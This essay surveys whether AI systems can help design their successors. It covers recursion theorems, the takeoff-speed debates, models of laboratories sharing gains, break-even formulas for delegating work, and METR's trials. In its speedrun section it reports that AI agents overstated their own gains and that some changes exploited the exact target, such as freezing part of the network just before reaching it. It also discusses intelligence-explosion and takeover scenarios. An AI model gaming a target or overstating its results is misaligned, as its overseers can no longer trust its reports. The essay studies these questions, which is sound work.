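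A finite program can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. Programmers do this with a trick von Neumann used, which can be written in English as: Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this order writes out the whole order again. The reader carries out the words outside the quotation marks and copies the words inside them, which serve as the description.

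Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the 1930s, extends the trick from printing to any task. For any mechanical rule that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees that at least one program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A programmer can therefore write "take my own complete code and do the following with it", and some program will do so without anyone supplying the code from outside. Zhang and colleagues choose a rule that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, so that the simulation always finishes, then scores the result and outputs an edited program. By the theorem, some program applies this rule to itself.

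They prove several things about such programs:

- Some finite series of self-edits leads from an introspective program of this kind to any other program at all.
- If a finite system receives no copy of its code from outside, and it can work out and carry out any edit to itself, it must contain a description of itself and the machinery to read that description.
- No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement.

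The first result shows that no design is out of reach in principle, but it gives no reason to think that an introspective program would find a better design before the universe ended. In the proof, the program steps through every possible text in order, accepting each change, until it reaches the one it is looking for. There are about 10³⁰¹ texts of just 1,000 binary digits.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system below some threshold of self-knowledge will stall or get worse as it revises itself, while one above it can keep improving. They base this on an analogy with von Neumann's work and leave open whether the change would be sharp or gradual. They have no scale for measuring how close a system is to the threshold.

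Their verdict on current language models is also separate from the theorems. They review published experiments and conclude that models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests some private access to itself, but Song and colleagues tested 21 models for a similar advantage and found none. Zhang and colleagues add that a model has far too many weights, the numbers set in training, to fit in the text it can handle at once. They also find no established evidence that a released model can inspect and control its own weights.

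Even if the verdict is right, it has little bearing on whether a weak system can help design its successor. The second theorem requires that nobody give the system its own code, but engineers at AI companies routinely do. They can give a model the training code, records of past experiments and test results, and run the changes it suggests. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system can avoid the requirement this way, but describe it as dependent on outside support. Their threshold therefore concerns improvement without people, which demands much more of a system than helping engineers does.

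People are also a counterexample to the broader claim that designers need deep knowledge of themselves. Yampolskiy pointed out that a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and that a machine might face the same difficulty at every level. He called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. But human engineers don't understand their own brains, and they understand little about how trained networks produce their answers. They still build better networks, mostly by changing the training recipe and measuring the results. A machine could improve its successor's recipe in the same way, without simulating itself or its successor.

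### Quantity and quality

Economists who model AI progress often measure research effort as a single total, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same goes for copies of a weak model. A company could run a million copies and never get the idea it needs, because no copy is capable of having it.

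This is a good objection to simple totals, but it doesn't show that the students are useless, because much of a leading researcher's week goes on work that other people could do. If students did half of the week's work, the researcher would have twice as much time for the rest. If they did 80%, the researcher would have five times as much, less the time spent explaining and checking. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, and AI performs a growing share of them. In that model, a weak system starts to help when it can do one worthwhile task more cheaply than a person. It doesn't need to match Radford at anything, though the tasks it cannot do will limit how much it helps.

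Many attempts can also make up for low quality, as long as each one has some chance of success. If a model finds a useful improvement in 1% of its attempts, then 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of success. Tadepalli's example depends on cases where the chance is zero, so more attempts don't help. Copies of one model also have worse odds than these figures, because they share blind spots.

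Yampolskiy describes the extreme case, in which a machine tries every possible program up to some size and keeps one that it can prove is better. This needs almost no intelligence and is guaranteed to succeed if a better program exists and can be proven better. But it's hopeless in practice because there are far too many programs. He notes that brute force might still succeed if the smallest self-improving program turned out to be very small. Otherwise, even if each attempt takes little compute, the search needs a designer that can narrow down which programs to try.

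A search also pays only if someone can tell the good attempts from the bad ones cheaply. An attempt is worth making when

p × V > g + c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success, g is the cost of generating an attempt and c is the cost of checking it. Suppose a success is worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $1 to generate. If an automatic test costs $2, the model is worth running when it succeeds more than 0.03% of the time. If checking takes $500 of a researcher's time, it must succeed more than 5% of the time. The same model could therefore be well above the usefulness threshold at making code run faster, where a computer can time the result, and well below it at proposing research directions, where a fair trial can take months.

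The test must be accurate as well as quick. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is good, and the test passes every good attempt and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 11 will pass, and 10 of them will be bad. The usual remedy is to put the attempts that pass through slower, more reliable tests, with a person doing the final check.

These replies still leave a narrower version of the argument, that quantity is a poor substitute for quality when a task can't be split up, when each attempt has almost no chance of success, or when checking is slow and expensive. Choosing what to work on next may well have all of these features. But people can make that choice, so a chain can begin with other work. Yampolskiy observed in 2015 that teams of people and machines had done very well at chess and theorem proving, and that it would be surprising if they had no advantage in designing AI.

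### Smooth trends and hidden thresholds

Some sceptics treat the record of AI progress as evidence that no critical level exists. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that scaling laws undermine the defence that AI just hasn't reached that level yet. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. These formulas have held smoothly over a more than millionfold increase in scale. He finds no phase transition in them and no "sudden emergence of self-accelerating redesign".

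Smooth scaling curves are reasonable evidence that networks don't gain general ability suddenly on reaching a certain size, since the curves ought to show a jump if they did. But a scaling law predicts only how good a model will be for a given amount of compute. The dispute about usefulness is over how much a model of a given quality contributes to the next one. If a model found a better training recipe, developers would move to a new curve, and each curve could still be smooth.

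El Louadi's main chart is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows a smooth line of falling error from 2012 to 2025 next to steep curves for a predicted explosion. He says he made the line by converting growth in training compute into expected error with a scaling law. Because the formula is smooth and the growth rate is steady, the line would be smooth however the models actually performed.

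His second chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the chart doesn't show whether the gains shrank because of diminishing returns or because scores were nearing the maximum.

Smoothly rising scores can hide a threshold below which a model is useless. Suppose a research task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right. A successful attempt saves a researcher ten hours, and every attempt takes an hour to check.

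| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average hours saved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | −0.9 |
| 95% | 7.7% | −0.2 |
| 96% | 13% | 0.3 |
| 98% | 36% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 61% | 5.1 |

On a benchmark that tests single steps, the model's score would rise slowly from 90% to 99%. Over the same range, using the model goes from wasting the researcher's time to saving about five hours per attempt. Below about 95.5%, a sensible researcher wouldn't use it for this work, so its contribution would stay at zero up to that point and then start to climb. Mistakes do less harm in real work, because models can notice and fix some of them.

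Averaging can hide thresholds too. Suppose a model always fails each question on a 1,000-question test until it reaches the level of ability that question requires, and always passes it after that. If the required levels are spread evenly, the average score rises in a nearly straight line, even though each skill arrives suddenly. The few skills that matter for designing a successor could arrive anywhere along that line.

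The return threshold is even harder to see in a smooth trend, because compounding starts slowly. In Turing's pile, k could rise from 0.98 to 1.02 without any visible jump. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that AI can perform also rises smoothly, but whether progress eventually accelerates depends on whether certain rates of return exceed 1.

None of this is evidence of a hidden threshold. Someone who claims that today's systems are useless as designers, or that the next one will suddenly become useful, has to say which work they mean and show the change in what researchers get done. Benchmark curves are compatible with either claim, and also with no sharp change.

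## Accounts without a single threshold

I. J. Good imagined people doing all the designing until a machine could take over. Other writers have described chains in which the designer is a team of people and machines, an economy of tools, or a group of laboratories that learn from each other. These accounts don't require any one machine to go from being useless at design to doing all of it, but they differ on how fast progress should be and what would prove them wrong.

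### Handing over research piece by piece

The blog Planned Obsolescence described gradual delegation when GPT-4, released in 2023, was the leading model. Researchers hand a few simple jobs to the current models, which makes the next models slightly easier to build. Those models can do harder and more varied jobs, so researchers hand over more of the work and save more time. If nothing blocks this, researchers can eventually hand over everything. By then progress has already sped up a great deal, whereas in Good's account it starts to speed up only at that point.

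The post's evidence was anecdotal. One researcher, for example, had put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was offline. This shows the researcher preferred to work with ChatGPT, but not that anyone built the next model sooner.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already given the main argument for expecting this pattern. A slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out how to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Mediocre self-improvers will therefore come before great ones. Developers want their systems to be useful, so they will use the mediocre version as soon as it helps.

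Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage three years later, then debated Christiano directly in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano asked why machines would overtake human researchers only once they could double their own ability in ten seconds, rather than as soon as they worked about as fast as people. Suppose human researchers add 10 units of progress a year, while AI systems add 1 unit in the first year and double their contribution each year. The yearly totals are then 11, 12, 14, 18 and 26. The machines overtake the people in the fifth year, but the total never doubles from one year to the next. Christiano expected AI systems at the crossover to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double their productivity.

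Gradual progress can still be very fast. Christiano suggested that after AI first makes all AI research twice as fast, the next doubling in speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all these later doublings together would fit within twelve months.

Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky rejected this test because he expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep economic growth at around 5% a year until a very powerful AI kills everyone. He is right that output is a poor measure of a chain's progress, because it depends on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

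The speed of AI research is a better test. Gradual delegation predicts that people and AI together will make AI progress twice as fast for some time before they make it ten times as fast. The account would be wrong if research went from barely faster to ten times faster within one generation. It would also be in doubt if researchers handed over most of their work and progress did not speed up.

### Whether gradual inputs give gradual outputs

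Yudkowsky's main objection is that an invention's precursors need not have done a proportionate share of what the invention does. The first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical only about an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was an aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the speed. He says a mediocre self-improver may well come before a great one, but the gap could be five years or five days.

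Yudkowsky also relies on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers do try to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that this only explains away the one case we know, which still shows that a small change to a brain can open up a very wide range of skills. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also questions the comparison, because human success may come less from superior individuals than from superior groups, through innovations such as language. The chimpanzee case does show that sudden gains are possible, but we can infer little from it about how likely they are when thousands of engineers test whether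 each small change helps.

Yudkowsky's most precise example is again a nuclear pile, with its "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. By the arithmetic of Turing's pile, one idea leads to 1,000 in total at 0.999 and to an unlimited number at 1.001. But after 100 rounds, the totals are still only about 95 and 105. A round in a nuclear pile takes a fraction of a second, so the difference soon becomes enormous. A chain with a new generation every four months would need 33 years to complete 100 rounds, and at 1.001 the gain per round would take about 230 years to double.

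Crossing the line therefore causes a sudden change only if the factor quickly rises well above 1 or the rounds become very short. Yudkowsky can imagine both. In one scenario he sketched for Christiano, an AI system rebuilds itself several times, and its excited developers then give it ten times the compute. This is possible in principle, but each rebuild would have to take far less time than training a new model does now.

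Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky argued that it broke the trend in playing strength even though it added little to earlier AI techniques. Christiano attributed the jump to a rise in spending. Fast progress is easier in a field that has had little funding, and Go programs had been written by single programmers before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He expected that by the time AI could transform research, companies would be spending so much on it that no cheap leaps of this kind would remain. A leap by a project with an ordinary budget would be evidence against his view, but not one that followed a tenfold rise in spending.

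Christiano also predicted that people would have "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding a lot before anything more dramatic happened. At the time, he thought Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, was not yet useful. Less than five years later, Anthropic credited Claude with most of the code the company merged, so his forecast has held up fairly well for coding. Yudkowsky had accepted that such precursors would exist and said that his more confident claims were about a later stage, so this doesn't refute him. But the case for a sudden change now depends on work other than writing code.

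### Tools and institutions

A tool that cannot design anything can still help produce its successor. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. His strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was for a group to use each improvement in its tools and methods to work on the next one. For example, if a text editor saves its programmers an hour a day, they can spend that hour building a better editor.

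The economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to improve them further, and hopes to get far enough ahead to more or less take over the world. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson pointed out that Engelbart had come very close to this plan. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, and his skilled team went on to pioneer the mouse, graphical interfaces and videoconferencing. Yet the team never pulled away from the rest of the world, and its inventions spread to everybody else. This is good evidence that a feedback loop between tools does not guarantee a runaway lead. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people still had to supply all the ideas for Engelbart's tools.

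*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the argument that followed. Hanson grants that AI will improve AI, but he expects the gains to be spread across the economy. Useful tools and knowledge are scattered among many firms that trade with and copy one another, so a project trying to outpace them all would have to match their combined progress. If it does 1% of the world's relevant research and becomes ten times as productive, it still does only about 9% of the new total. To equal everyone else combined, it would have to become 99 times as productive and leak none of its discoveries.

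Yudkowsky replied that general intelligence depends on fairly simple algorithms and doesn't need a large store of parts gathered from across the economy. By 2021 he thought AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation that progress would be smooth and come from specialised systems. The blogger Scott Alexander adds in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains, and that machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading.

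These events count against Hanson's forecast of what AI would look like. They count less against his claim about where progress comes from, since AI companies still buy chips from other firms and read each other's papers. His assumption that each project is small is weaker. A company that already did 20% of AI research would need to become only four times as productive to match all its rivals combined.

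In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding takes the economic view further. He argues that the newest tools have always helped to build newer ones, and that computer programs already do design calculations no person could do. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Although faster chips helped Intel design new ones, its percentage growth had slowed, as had Google's, because other forces held them back.

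Vinding doubts that software engineers are the main thing slowing AI down. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, chips and energy would soon become the bottleneck, and further progress would require a larger economy. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent trends make him sceptical that it will do so again.

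Hanson and Vinding both predict that AI will keep progressing at roughly the same pace as the industries that supply it. If one developer pulled further ahead of its rivals over several generations, that would count against both of them. Vinding would also be wrong if AI research kept accelerating while the supply of chips and energy grew no faster than before.

Intel may be a poor guide in one respect, because faster chips made its engineers more productive but didn't increase their number. If AI systems could do everything an engineer does, a company could add researchers by running more copies.

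### The last human task

The change at that point depends on how much work people still do and how fast the machines are. Suppose a research project would take a human team 100 days. If AI systems do 90% of the work at 100 times human speed and people do the rest, the project takes 10.9 days, 10 of which are spent on the human share. If the machines take over that share at the same speed, the project takes one day. The last handover therefore makes research 10.9 times faster, more than the roughly 9.2-fold speedup from all the earlier handovers combined.

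The general rule is

gain from the last handover = 1 + h × (S − 1)

where h is the share of the original work that people still do, and S is how many times faster than people the machines work.

| Share of work people still do | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 10.9 | 100.9 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

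Christiano expects something like the lower left of this table. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be adding only a little to its output. A good reason to expect this is that companies would gain so much from handing over the last jobs that they would do it while the machines were still poor at them. Suppose that in the 100-day project, the machines need five times as long for the last 10% of the work as for the same amount of other work. The project would take 1.4 days without people, against 10.9 with them. Handing over the last jobs early would turn the large jump into several smaller ones.

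This works only if the last job is still useful when done poorly. If that job is choosing which experiments to run, and the machines choose badly, finishing eight times sooner doesn't help. A law or company rule might also require people to approve each step long after machines could do it well. Christiano conceded this point to Yudkowsky. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't use it, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then later become willing.

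The last handover changes what limits the work, even without a jump in speed. Until then, the project takes at least 10 days, however many AI systems the company runs. Afterwards, doubling the number of AI systems could halve the time if the work can be split up. Better AI would then add directly to the supply of researchers, which could strengthen the feedback.

Vinding would expect some other limit to take over immediately. If each project in the same example also needed five days of computing for its experiments, however fast the researchers were, the last handover would cut the time from 15.9 days to 6. That is a speedup of about 2.7 times instead of 10.9.

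### Several laboratories

An AI laboratory's improvements also help its competitors, who read its papers, hire its staff and use its models. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can therefore be self-amplifying, meaning gains lead to larger gains, even when no single laboratory is. People usually ask instead whether one company's AI systems can drive its own progress.

The smallest example has two laboratories, A and B. Each unit of gain at a laboratory leads to 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next round, after allowing for the greater difficulty of further progress. Alone, either laboratory would see a gain of 10 shrink to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4. Now suppose each unit of gain also leads to 0.4 units at the other laboratory. If A starts with a gain of 10 and B with nothing, the rounds go as follows:

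| Round | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 |

In round 2, for example, A gets 0.7 × 7 from its own previous gain and 0.4 × 4 from B's. Each unit of gain produces 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units across the pair, so the total gain grows by 10% every round. But A's own gains shrink at first, so a laboratory that looked only at its own results might conclude that the feedback was dying out.

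For laboratories of different strengths, Burtsev puts the ratios in a grid, or matrix, and calculates its spectral radius. This is the factor by which gains eventually multiply each round. For two laboratories with own ratios a and b, and transfers c and d between them, it is

½ × [a + b + √((a − b)² + 4cd)]

With own ratios of 0.7 and transfers of 0.4, this gives ½ × (1.4 + 0.8) = 1.1. The transfers appear only as the product c × d, so they raise the factor only if help goes both ways. If B learns from A and gives nothing back, d is zero and the factor stays at 0.7. Many weak links can also raise the factor above 1. Ten laboratories with own ratios of only 0.5 would reach 1.04 if each unit of gain at one led to 0.06 units at each of the nine others.

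Burtsev also simulated three larger arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the return threshold. In the second, three members of an open community are all below the threshold but share a lot. In the third, rival blocs spend more on research but pass improvements on slowly. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway between present ability and the ceiling of current methods, and superintelligence at 80% of the way.

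The rival blocs reach AGI first, after about nine years. But the open community gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, against about 4.4 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories, even though it uses a third less research effort than the blocs. Burtsev chose all of these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The comparison shows how sharing can matter more than the amount of research effort once gains begin to compound.

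The model's assumption that each laboratory has its own stock of possible improvements favours this result, because a discovery at A then makes B more productive without using up anything B might have found. Real laboratories often chase the same ideas. If A and B would both have found an improvement within a month of each other, sharing it saves B little time. Two laboratories with different strengths should therefore help each other more than two that run the same experiments.

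If this account is right, progress should accelerate across the whole field, and the acceleration should weaken when companies stop publishing or cut off access to their models. If a laboratory cut itself off for several generations and kept accelerating as fast as before, that would be evidence that its progress didn't depend on other laboratories.

### What happens to the threshold worry

Gradual delegation removes the need for a machine that can design a whole successor. It replaces the single usefulness threshold with one for each job, and the early ones can be low. This answers the worry that a chain could never start, but some jobs may have thresholds that no system passes for a long time. The mixed team of people and machines also still has to pass the return threshold.

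The argument from tools goes further, because Engelbart's tools helped their makers without having any intelligence. On this account, a machine doesn't have to reach a certain level of intelligence to be useful. But Engelbart's laboratory and Intel show that useful help need not lead to compounding growth. If Vinding is right, a company's own feedback can't sustain an explosion for long, and the whole economy has to pass the return threshold.

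Burtsev's result doesn't change the usefulness threshold, since laboratories whose AI systems don't help with research have no such gains to share. But it means that the group, rather than any single laboratory, has to pass the return threshold. The group could fall back below that threshold of 1 if its members became more secretive, even if their models kept getting better. Anyone who claims that AI progress has become self-amplifying should therefore say whether they mean one company, the AI industry or the whole economy.

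## Testing whether a system helps its designers

The direct way to test whether an AI system helps its designers is to compare what people achieve with it to what they would achieve without it. This difference, called the system's uplift, can be negative. For a single job, a short calculation shows how reliable a system must be for its help to be worthwhile.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a researcher can do a job alone in time h. Instructing an AI system and checking its output takes time c, and the system gets the job right with probability p. When it fails, the researcher does the whole job by hand. The average time with the system is then

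c + (1 − p) × h

which is less than h only if

p > c / h

If a designer needs 60 minutes to do a job alone, and 20 to instruct the system and check its work, the system must succeed more than a third of the time to save time overall. This assumes the designer does the whole job alone whenever the system fails. The job then takes 62 minutes on average at a 30% success rate, and 56 at 40%. Running the model adds little to the cost of the designer's time. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, on tasks of the length the models complete half the time.

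The ratio of c to h also limits the possible gain. Even a perfect system leaves the 20 minutes of instructing and checking, so this job can get at most three times faster. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, assumes the same routine: an expert asks GPT-5 for a draft, assesses it, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that review in this test takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task. The routine can therefore be at most about 3.7 times faster than working alone, even if the model writes its drafts instantly. The 100-times speedup in OpenAI's announcement counts only the model's working time. With GPT-5, the full routine is between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster than working alone, depending on how much work a failed draft leaves for the expert.

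The break-even rule is too strict when people can repair a failed draft. If a repair takes 30 minutes in the example above, the researcher spends 50 minutes on the job even if the system never succeeds outright. But the rule is too lenient when the researcher misses mistakes. Suppose the system succeeds 40% of the time, the researcher overlooks one failure in ten, and each missed failure later takes five hours to fix. The average time rises from 56 minutes to about 70, which is longer than working alone would take if the researcher's own work had no such faults.

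Overlooked mistakes often harm someone other than the person who missed them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and can delegate, with almost no effort, to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Delegating can benefit the worker by saving effort but still harm the institution, which bears most of the consequences of failure. A test of uplift should therefore count everyone's hours, including those of an engineer who finds the fault a month later.

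The same threshold applies to retries. After a failure the researcher faces the same choice again, so another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds c/h. That chance is usually lower the second time, because a job the system has already failed is probably hard.

### From many thresholds to one curve

A researcher does many kinds of job, each with its own ratio of c to h. Suppose five jobs each take the researcher an hour, and instructing the system and checking its work take 6, 12, 24, 36 and 48 minutes respectively. The break-even success rates are then 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The table assumes that the system has the same success rate on all five jobs and that the researcher uses it only where it saves time.

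| Success rate | Jobs worth delegating | Minutes saved out of 300 | Minutes saved if instructing and checking take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 30% | 2 | 18 | 33 |
| 50% | 3 | 48 | 87 |
| 70% | 4 | 90 | 147 |
| 90% | 5 | 144 | 207 |

The total saving never jumps, because the saving on each job starts at zero when the system passes the threshold for that job and grows from there. Each threshold only makes the curve a little steeper, so with hundreds of jobs the curve would look smooth.

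Halving the time for instructing and checking also halves every threshold. At a 50% success rate, it raises the saving from 48 minutes to 87, almost as much as raising the success rate to 70% would.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar curve for the choice between an AI agent, which carries out a task by itself, and a chat assistant. The agent is the better choice on a task if its lead in reliability is at least

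K / C

where K is the extra cost in time and inconvenience of using the agent, and C is the cost of a failure. If K is $5 and the agent succeeds 10 percentage points more often, it is worth using wherever a failure costs at least $50. With a 20-point lead it becomes worth using from $25. The share of tasks that people should give to agents rises gradually with the lead, at a rate that depends on how widely the costs of failure vary.

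The curve is smooth only if the break-even rates for research jobs are spread out. If most were close to 60%, a system would add little until it reached that rate and a lot soon afterwards. Nobody has measured this spread for AI research.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best way to find out what people would have done without AI is to decide at random when they can use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and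 METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use it for that job. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers took 19% longer on the jobs where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at telling long jobs from short ones, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

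Screen recordings showed the developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the break-even rule, h was small because they knew their projects so well, while c was large because the AI lacked information about each project's unwritten rules. The slowdown was greater on jobs they knew better. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or to developers working on unfamiliar code.

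The developers could also choose not to use AI on jobs where it was available. A developer who knew c, h and p for every job would use AI only where it saved time, and would never be slower on average. So the slowdown suggests that the developers often misjudged which side of the threshold a job was on. But some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been willing to lose a little time for that.

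METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

METR regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which jobs they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs for the same reason, and one completed none of the jobs assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one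 job had taken.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the jobs that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six jobs and 70% on four others of the same length. The average saving is 31%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial finds 5%. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding up these developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it says its data are only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

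A trial could choose at random which developers may use AI and apply that choice to all their work, so that they wouldn't be tempted to hold back particular tasks. But more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. METR has also suggested shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

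Faster programming helps a chain only if it leads to better models, so a more direct test is to ask AI systems to improve a training recipe. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as possible. Contributors set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026 and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. In an April note, METR (2026) points out that much larger models now use some of the contributors' ideas. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, for example, were trained with the Muon optimiser, a method of adjusting a network's weights that began in the contest.

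In a July study, METR (2026) compared what people and AI agents achieve there for the same money. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record, and raised the model's estimates because it had underestimated the two contributors' hours. Together, these estimates suggest that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that fail, and costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

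METR then gave six AI models the 78th record, from March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. The models could run experiments in parallel on 32 graphics processors. The models' own scores overstated their progress, because anyone who tries hundreds of variations will find some that look faster by luck, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had gained nothing. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had gained about 1.5% and 1%.

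At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of their runs, while the human figure leaves out computing costs and the work behind any published papers that contributors used. METR also thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful experiments, but it doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the largest gain.

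METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than the agent. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. On smaller budgets the agents were better value, so they had passed the usefulness threshold on this task, but they then ran out of improvements they could find. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which is uncertain. If each 1% improvement cost only $1,000 in human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

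The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two strongest agents' ideas, but these accounted for only around 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs", meaning small adjustments to settings that were unlikely to help with other models. He liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, which it found by timing each training step. Other changes exploited the exact target, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached it.

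Starting from a recent record made the task harder, because the easy gains were gone and earlier agents had already contributed. But METR had good reason to start there, because in test runs from a 2024 record, the models reproduced later improvements, probably from their training data. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after the 78th.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR's study did not include three newer models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. METR also tested only agents working alone. A person who chose the ideas and left the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone, but METR has not yet measured this.

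### Unpublished research questions

A speedrun gives researchers a clear target and a quick measurement, and much of AI research has neither. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

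They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and run hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

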